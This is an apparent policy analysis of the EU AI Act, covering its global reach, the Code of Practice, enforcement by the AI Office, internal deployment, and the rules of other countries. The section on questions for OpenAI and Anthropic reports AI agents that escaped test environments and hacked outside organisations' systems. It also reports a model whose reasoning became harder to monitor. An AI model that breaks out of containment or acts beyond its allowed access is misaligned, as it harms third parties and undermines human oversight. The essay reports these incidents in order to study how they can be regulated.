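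The same rule would be less effective in a small market. Even the cheaper way of complying at the outset costs €500 million: €300 million for the safeguard and €200 million in lost profit elsewhere. If the developer earned only €400 million in the regulating market, it would leave. This helps explain why people discuss a Brussels effect more often than a Nairobi or Santiago effect, and why smaller states might gain from writing common rules.

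Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers abroad may take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. If so, a safeguard required by the EU could raise profit outside Europe, and the developer would apply it everywhere even if making a separate version for Europe cost nothing. A developer's home government can discourage this. Crum notes that, since Donald Trump's re-election, the US government has identified closely with its technology companies and objected to European digital rules.

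A developer that tries to leave the EU market by closing its European website could still have legal duties there if it keeps using the model internally, as Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The AI Act sets the legal duties, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting industry and other groups. Its final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, including the frontier developers.

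A developer that follows this chapter first writes a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks. It then evaluates the model before release, including through adversarial testing, and must give outside evaluators a role. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), the resulting model report covers how the developer evaluated the model, the conditions of the adversarial testing, how it assessed systemic risks and how it will report incidents. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, by deadlines that depend on severity.

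These steps should inform one another. If a released model helps someone carry out an attack that the tests had suggested was beyond it, the developer should use the incident report to revise the tests. Christoph values this connection more than any single duty, but notes that there is no system yet for feeding incident data back into evaluations. In February 2026, the criteria for a "serious" incident were also still partly undefined.

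According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, though they must keep the underlying documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. An outside researcher may therefore learn that a developer tested for a danger but not learn enough to judge the quality of the test.

Crum describes the AI Act as very procedural. This makes it easier to apply to a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets a company comply by documenting tests it would have run anyway.

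### Who signed the Code

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

xAI's partial signature is close to a full one for preventing severe harm, since the chapter it accepted contains the framework, evaluations and incident reports. Meta's refusal is more significant, but it does not exempt Meta from anything in the Act. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by the law and may show compliance by other means. However, the Commission has indicated that it may look favourably on signatories when it assesses compliance and sets fines.

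*MÖVE* allows a rough comparison of transparency between signatories and other developers. Among 39 models, those from signatories scored an average of 27.6 on its transparency measure, against 26.3 for the others. Signatories did clearly better at explaining how to use their models (63.0 per cent against 46.8), but worse on training data (45.1 against 51.2) and on computing power and energy (5.6 against 16.7).

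This comparison is weak evidence about the Code's effect. Non-signatories' models are more often open-weight, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters has to explain much of how the model works. The Code also directs a lot of information to regulators and to firms that build on the models, so a developer could disclose far more to the AI Office without improving its public score. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of openness.

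### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

Joel Christoph argued in an April 2026 essay, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe than data-protection rules were. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected consent and stored and processed data, and then had no financial reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it, giving European customers a full risk assessment and other customers whatever their own law requires. Producing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model.

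Iradukunda argued the opposite in the 2025 paper, predicting that signatories will treat the Code as their global baseline. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to a product that uses it in a particular country, and customising the model for each market would be expensive.

They disagree less about frontier models than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because reducing their risks may eventually mean changing the model itself. In that case, EU requirements could affect practice worldwide if the EU specifies them early enough. They still disagree about how much of what the Code asks for changes the model.

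A developer can easily prepare different documents for different markets. Testing is much harder to separate by market, because a developer that evaluates a model for the AI Office learns the same thing about the model it sells elsewhere, though it may still fix a flaw only for Europeans. Security against theft is harder still to separate, since anyone who steals a model's parameters from one data centre can use them anywhere.

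Safeguards fall in between. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests would need a second version for the model to behave differently elsewhere, but it can switch a filter on or off for particular customers. Anthropic already varies safeguards this way between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and could presumably do the same for a European version.

A company that can vary its safeguards by market may still choose not to. Anthropic applied Fable 5's new classifier worldwide after the American order in June. This is imperfect evidence for the Brussels effect, because the pressure came from Anthropic's own government.

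Others expect companies to look for ways around the Act. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) reports Yew and colleagues' argument that firms will exploit the Act's geographical limits to keep serving Europeans while avoiding its requirements. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the final Act, predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Crum attributes this prediction partly to differences in how easily companies can avoid the rules or separate their European operations.

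The AI Office can make splitting less attractive by making its paperwork useful elsewhere. In the February article, Christoph proposed a standard summary for every evaluation, stating the model version tested, the evaluators' level of access, their methods and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Canberra could then decide whether to accept the test instead of commissioning another. Without a common format, a developer might have to prepare a different package for each government. In a later essay, Christoph warns that companies are already building packages around their own interpretations of the rules, and that these will become costly to unify.

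A standard format would help good evaluations spread, but it would not improve weak ones. Christoph acknowledges that the format also has less appeal for countries that want their own testing industry, because they may prefer to pay for domestic evaluations.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures by 2,973 companies around the world and found that 13 per cent had a formal framework for governing AI (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). Of those, 53 per cent referred to the EU AI Act. Of the companies that referred to it, 47 per cent had headquarters outside the EU.

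The last percentage describes a small group. Thirteen per cent of 2,973 is about 387 companies, of which about 205 cite the Act. About 96 of these are outside the EU, or 3 per cent of the sample. The published percentages are rounded, so the exact number could be from about 91 to 102. About 34 of these non-EU companies, or 35 per cent, are American.

The Act applies to foreign companies whose systems reach people in the EU, so having headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company. Hajdari's article explains this rule, but earlier it describes the companies outside the EU as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. Many of the 96 companies may cite the Act because it binds them. The foundation itself describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to comply.

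Citing a law is also weak evidence of changed conduct. A company can quickly add the AI Act to a policy document, and one that already had careful procedures may mention the Act to reassure investors. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight. The Act might have caused this, but it is at least as likely that only the more diligent foreign companies mention it.

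Practices that take more work are much rarer. Only 12.4 per cent of companies worldwide have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to carry out these reviews. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. A better study would follow the same companies over time and check whether their testing or products changed after the Act took effect.

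Even that study would provide little evidence about frontier safety, because most companies in the sample use AI rather than train the most capable models. The foundation says that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned with parts of the Code to keep their access to the European market. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the signatures which safety practices these companies would otherwise have lacked.

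### Signs of change at frontier developers

The clearest changes so far are in what frontier developers document. Christoph expected the first model reports under the Code in spring 2026. A company that prepares one for the AI Office would not have written it in that form without the EU. This counts as influence, but only a modest amount if the report covers tests the company already ran.

The EU's influence on developers is harder to isolate because California regulates them too. Senate Bill 53, signed two months after the Code appeared, requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. But the EU and California define serious harm differently, so researchers could look for tests that only the European rules require and check whether developers apply the results to models they sell elsewhere.

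Complaints about cost provide some indirect evidence that the Act affects developers abroad. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Act imposes significant compliance costs on American companies and could weaken them against Chinese competitors. If so, these companies are not simply ignoring it. But compliance costs include spending on lawyers and documents, so high costs do not show that a model became safer.

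It is hard to find a case where the AI Act changed a frontier model's safeguards as visibly as the American order changed Fable 5's. The Act may have had effects that aren't publicly known, because developers rarely say why they delayed a model or added a safeguard. Even if its effect was weak before enforcement began in August 2026, it could be stronger later.

### Products withheld from Europe

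Developers sometimes delay products in Europe or withhold them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, relative to their US release. Meta did so most often, for about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

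The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data-protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but their data ends before the Commission could enforce the Act.

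These figures suggest that frontier developers rarely leave the EU over its rules. They usually release models there at the same time as in the United States, and a delay may affect only some ways of using a model. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days late in the EU, while it was the highest-performing model on GovAI's measure, but European software developers could use it through the API from the start. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

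The GDPR, the law that made the Brussels effect famous, also gave companies a reason to launch AI products elsewhere first. Companies could therefore separate the European market from the rest, at least for a while, which weakens the claim that digital products are inherently indivisible. But delaying a launch is much easier than producing a second model, so these cases don't show that developers would maintain a less safe version for the rest of the world.

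The comparison with Britain also suggests that delays depend partly on how authorities apply a law. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law requires of language models. Faster guidance could reduce the delays without weakening the law, while lighter enforcement might reduce both delays and compliance.

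### The 2026 changes to the Act

The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act, in June 2026. Supporters presented it as a way to simplify the rules and protect European competitiveness. Its most important change postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and healthcare. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the delay at sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

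In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Nagrath also wants further simplification. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that many of the issues that matter most to AI providers, including developers of GPAI models, remain unclear.

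The delay had little direct effect on frontier safety, because the duties on GPAI models had applied since August 2025 and their enforcement began on schedule. But Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a *de facto* effect most likely for high-risk products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. Companies outside the EU that were preparing these products for August 2026 can now wait. If they stop work that they had planned to apply worldwide, that will be good evidence that they were doing it because of the EU.

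Simpler rules can sometimes have more influence abroad. In the invented example, a filter for European users cost the developer €50 million, less than the €200 million it would lose by applying the safeguard everywhere. If the EU accepted a milder safeguard that cost the developer only €40 million in business elsewhere, the developer would apply it worldwide. People outside Europe would then get the milder safeguard instead of none, but Europeans would have less protection than before. Postponing a rule has no such advantage, because a company gains nothing by complying early with a rule that may change again.

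Repeated delays also affect whether developers believe the EU will apply the rules that remain. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) calls the Code the first major attempt to turn broad AI safety principles into enforceable measures, but argues that its success will depend on the political will and capacity to enforce it. In the example, a developer that stayed in Europe and ignored the rule would keep the full €12 billion, more than under any lawful option. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but fines will deter them only if they expect the Commission to impose them.

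## What the first EU enforcement shows

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the European Commission could only talk to companies that neglected them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power, exercised through its AI Office, to investigate and fine these companies. By early December it had used its new powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened a formal investigation of either.

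Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Office will usually begin by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the records a developer must keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

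If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

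Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The clause on compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A separate clause covers measures to reduce systemic risk, and it applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a frontier model before it can require a particular safeguard. The clause on withdrawing a model, a much more drastic step, has no such condition.

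A developer can also settle by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding against them.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

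Christoph says the maximum fine is lower, at 1 per cent of turnover, for refusing to provide information or access. The Act sets no lower maximum for this, so a developer that hides a bad test result risks as large a fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. Stan reported that in July, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law. A large fine on an American AI developer could therefore lead to tariffs that harm European exporters who have nothing to do with AI.

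### The size of the enforcement staff

Reports differ on how many people do this work. On 28 July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If these were all new posts in the same unit, it would have grown to 74, but the two figures are so close that they may describe largely the same people.

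Even 74 staff would be few. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising GPAI models by 2030. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office also supervises AI products whose provider built the underlying model, so its staff cannot all work on frontier safety.

Besides the Scientific Panel, the Office has outside help from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This may be especially useful for learning about incidents inside a company, which a small team in Brussels would be unlikely to discover by testing the finished model.

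### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. But after OpenAI's announcement, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission may not have passed the news on to Parliament.

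In early September, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first formal requests for information, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not sent requests to some other developers because it was already in close contact with them.

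On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. The Office also asked about external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. These may have been the requests that Virkkunen confirmed in September, although later reports date them to October.

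In a second, more specific round of questions, the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the last replies on 24 November, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this the next day but would not say how many incidents the companies had reported.

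On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not found that either company had broken the law.

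This is quite fast by the standards of EU regulation. Christoph points to the precedent of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and then against several other companies. It imposed no fines in those cases during the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions.

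The requests fairly clearly led OpenAI and Anthropic to give the AI Office information that they had not provided voluntarily. It is less clear whether the Commission has changed how they test their agents. Both companies had strong reasons of their own to prevent another break-in, and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had also demanded documents from them. Their replies may describe new precautions, but that alone would not show that the EU prompted them.

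### Whether the Act covers a test

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act also exempts models built and used only for scientific research and development. The aim was to protect innovation and scientific freedom. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing.

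An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument. The official said that the Commission would not police the testing stage, but that the Act could apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and has customers in the EU.

This argument is somewhat awkward, because harming a company that serves Europeans is different from selling them a model. The law firm CMS discussed a related problem in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The Act also covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but CMS found it unclear whether the Act would apply if a developer blocked its model in the EU and someone still used it to hack European systems.

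People familiar with the Commission's plans also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that, for models the Act covers, this duty applies during development, before release. So if a developer later sells a model, the Commission could ask whether the developer had properly assessed the danger of testing it.

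The risk-assessment argument seems stronger, because it relies on a duty already in the Act rather than on a broad idea of market effects. But the Commission would still have to explain how a duty can cover development when Article 2(8) exempts development activity. It could answer that the exemption protects the research itself, while Article 55 concerns what the developer must know and do about the risks of a model it intends to sell.

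Some of the tests might also fall outside the exemption, which applies only before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that one of the two models involved in OpenAI's incident was its flagship, Sol. If customers in the EU could already use the same version, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on Article 2(8). The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real systems, but the companies could reply that they had planned closed tests and that an agent's escape does not turn a closed test into a real-world one.

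The safety duties already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could also argue in its defence that a fine would punish conduct from before the Commission had that power.

The answers to the AI Office's second round of questions would help with both of the Commission's arguments. The number of incidents that affected the EU bears on the market argument, and the companies' changes to their risk assessments may show what they had overlooked. If Scannell's reading prevails, however, the EU could regulate the finished model but not the tests in which these agents caused harm.

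### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer can also use a model inside the company for months, or permanently, without selling it. Researchers call this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo, of the private evaluator Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers it.

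There are good arguments that the Act covers at least some internal use. It applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes an exception for models used in purely internal processes. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer could not rely on it.

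Pistillo proposes reading the Act as covering internal deployment unless the developer built and uses the model only for scientific research. A company whose lawyers and engineers use a model in their daily work could hardly claim this exemption. A company that uses a model only to design its successors would have a better claim, even though this is one of the uses that safety researchers worry about most and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

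Location may be another obstacle, because the words "own use in the Union" fit a developer's office in Dublin much better than its headquarters in San Francisco. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A government can write such a rule for developers that work in its territory without first establishing a connection to its market.

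This limit could matter more as developers use their models to build the next ones. Pistillo cites OpenAI's stated aim of having "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer may also hold a model back from general release because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons protects customers from some dangers but weakens the EU's bargaining position, because the EU can't gain leverage by threatening to ban a model that nobody in Europe can buy. If the Act covers the model, the Commission can still fine the company based on its worldwide turnover, which includes sales of its other products. But the company would have good reason to argue in court that the Act doesn't cover the model.

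The EU may still learn something about developers' internal models from their reports on the models they sell. Under the Code, each report must describe how the developer uses the model to build or evaluate other models, and outline how the developer plans to improve it over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the AI Office briefed an advisory group in November on recent incidents and the automation of AI research.

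Commercial pressure may also limit how long developers keep their best models to themselves, since training is expensive and internal use brings in no sales. A model comes under the Act once it reaches the European market. That would be too late to prevent an accident in the months before release, however, and a company that gained enough from faster research might give up the sales.

### European safety staff inside developers

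*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams could see how a company contains its agents and what it does with models it never sells, and they might notice a problem before it became an incident.

The idea has some support from at least one developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. But these evaluators would be in a weaker position than officials with a legal right to stay, because Anthropic could choose whom to admit and what to show them.

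The AI Act does not clearly provide such a right. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model through technical means, and the Commission also says it can interview a company's staff during an investigation. Neither power gives it a permanent place inside the company, so Hungary's proposal would probably need a new law or the developers' consent. A developer under investigation might consent in order to settle its case, and the Commission could then make the promise binding.

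The US government could still block the arrangement. Its export-control order in June applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so European officials working there would have lost access too. An agreement that included the United States could prevent this. On 1 December, the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács called for an international agreement on developing AI safely (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

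### Developers' own definitions of safety

Even with full access, the AI Office would have to decide what counts as safe enough. Martino Lena argues that it still largely enforces definitions that the developers wrote. The Code requires developers to justify some choices, such as the level of risk they accept, but leaves them considerable freedom over what to explain and in how much detail.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Another company could count the same refusal as a failure and report its model as less dangerous, so a regulator comparing the two scores would be comparing different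 counting methods.

The same report states that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intended) as the main safeguard. More testing could help show whether this confidence was justified, but someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept before release, as OpenAI did here.

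Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and why. The Office could then identify and question companies that regularly make unusual choices, without setting a fixed standard for a technology that changes quickly.

This would have made the summer's events easier to judge. If OpenAI and Anthropic had recorded how secure a test environment had to be before they ran an agent in it, the AI Office could have compared their standards with each other and with what happened. But the list would not stop a developer from choosing a low standard, and a company could describe a weak precaution in great detail. The Office would still need its own view of what counts as an adequate precaution, and enough technical staff to defend that view against the developer's.

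## Rules and alliances of states without a frontier developer

The European Commission can fine a developer that neglects its duties. Most other governments without a frontier developer have no comparable power. Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that they should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models and instead prepare for what happens when people use them.

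### Leicht's case against steering development

Leicht addresses AI safety advocates, who have urged middle powers to pass strict laws, lobby Washington and Beijing, and support treaties. These efforts all try to influence AI development elsewhere through a middle power, and Leicht thinks middle powers have too little leverage for that. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice well designed, but thinks a developer that found a rule too burdensome could ask the US government for help, which would make serious enforcement unrealistic. Leicht also doubts that the Code adds enough to California's transparency rules to have been worth the effort.

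Leicht thinks foreign rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, because mid-level officials can then agree on the details and companies can build their compliance systems before opposition forms. The EU's data-protection law may have succeeded this way. Repeating this with AI is harder because heads of government now pay attention to it and American officials watch closely for foreign rules that affect their companies.

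Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports. Advocates in middle powers ask their own governments to use their limited bargaining power to benefit the whole world, and so the advocates lose credibility on questions where they could help. Leicht's example is the advocates' reluctance to support European data centres and frontier models, which he attributes to a fear of adding another competitor to the race.

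Leicht's alternative begins with defence against misuse. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have not prepared, and a government that cannot change a model can still pay for better defences. The economic danger is also greater for a middle power. If AI replaces workers, the United States can tax its AI companies and redistribute the money, but a country that imports its AI loses the wages and has no AI company to tax. Leicht accepts that a middle power that first became strong by pursuing its own interests might later regain some influence over AI development.

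The Commission's requests for information in the autumn got more from OpenAI and Anthropic than this argument suggests. But Leicht's prediction is about enforcement that harms a developer's interests, which the EU has not yet tried. Governments also have less need than advocates to choose between the two kinds of work. A small advocacy movement may have too few people and too little credibility to do both, whereas a finance ministry can fund hospital cybersecurity while another requires developers to test their models.

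### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues provide a partial test of Leicht's argument by recording what middle powers have written into their rules. In June and July 2026, they searched the official texts of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI.

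The researchers then looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models, or checking claims about them;
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

For each provision, the researchers recorded who had to act, at what stage and with what legal force. They recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search found nothing in an area. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Claude Opus proposed many of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

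The coding separates a document's legal status from the strength of its wording, because a guideline can use "must" without creating a legal duty. Most of the 94 provisions worded as firm requirements are in documents that are not legally binding.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions (fifteen by the count in the paper's conclusion) act in at least three of the four areas. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are legally binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none.

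The gap is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions found on it, only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow or require the organisation to check its own model or system, and most do not define a passing result.

According to the paper's abstract, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed results include two binding provisions that apply to developers: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. The Korean law may be missing from the abstract because it applies to "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and companies that only use AI. It seems safer to call South Korea a possible exception.

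South Korea also has a category for the most advanced models. To fall into it, a model must reach 10²⁶ operations in training, be state of the art, and meet a test of severity. In the EU, a tenth of that computing power is normally enough to trigger extra duties, so a model could have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

### Ambitious bills and borrowed regulators

The most demanding texts outside the EU are bills in Africa and Latin America. Kenya's 2026 bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Nigeria's bill also provides for accredited auditors and would require a minister to report on compliance each year. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

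Chile's bill would make evaluation mandatory for developers and users of AI systems, but two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues they did not expect it to pass in its present form. One said universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings, and both said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. South Africa is further behind. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April, so the researchers had nothing to code.

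The countries with the toughest proposals mostly have smaller AI industries. Schwab and colleagues ask whether a country's regulatory ambition falls as its AI industry grows, but say they cannot tell from their data. Countries with little AI industry may find it easier to propose strict rules because they have few companies to object. They also have less to offer a foreign developer in return for complying.

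Many of the rules already in force rely on a regulator's existing power over organisations that use AI, rather than its developers. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have outside specialists review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Although this is guidance, a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

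Japan uses government purchasing in a similar way. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before a public body starts using a generative AI system, and again after a major model update. A developer that wants the contract has to supply the evidence for these checks, wherever it built the model. If several large governments asked for the same tests, a developer might run them for every release. But Japan can impose this condition only on companies that want to sell to its government.

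Singapore publishes a voluntary testing toolkit, AI Verify, which names specific technical attacks that a company can try against its own system. India requires organisations to report certain events within six hours, including AI-assisted attacks on computer systems. That duty falls on the affected organisation, and the government learns little from the reports about how the developer tested the model.

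### How far the study tests Leicht's argument

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern the use of AI. In systemic risk assessment, 46 per cent of provisions assign the task to a public authority, but none of these clearly requires it to act before a model's release. These governments mostly monitor models that foreign companies have already finished.

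This supports Leicht's description of what middle powers can easily do. It is weaker evidence that they have adopted his strategy, which calls for better cyber defences and an economic plan as well as rules for banks and courts. The researchers excluded defence and national security, and did not examine industrial policy. A country could have hundreds of rules on AI use and still be unprepared for an AI-assisted attack.

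The study covers only the content of rules, so it also cannot show whether the attempts to steer development failed. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the data do not show whether OpenAI or Google changed a test because of it.

The method also favours the EU because the researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act. Another jurisdiction's different approach to the same danger could therefore look like a gap in its rules. The researchers acknowledge this, and warn against generalising from the twenty jurisdictions, which they did not choose at random.

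As a middle course, they suggest that a country without power over developers could keep a database of serious incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office, which could then investigate. Kenya, for example, could report a pattern of failures that no European user had noticed. This would give smaller states some indirect influence, but only while the AI Office was willing and able to act on their reports. The AI Office, as the better-resourced partner, would probably also decide which dangers to look for.

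### Bargaining through the chip supply chain

A few middle powers have a more direct source of leverage, because American developers cannot train frontier models without equipment and parts from abroad.

| What they supply | Main suppliers | Why AI chips need it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | They print the circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines for the most advanced chips |
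| Optics | Zeiss, Germany | Its mirrors direct the light inside ASML's machines |
| Materials | Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and JSR | Chipmakers need very pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | High-bandwidth memory supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them busy |

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that positions like these can give a country far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests. ASML's machines could be used to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. China is the largest producer of raw silicon but, by Liu's figures, depends on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69 per cent of its silicon.

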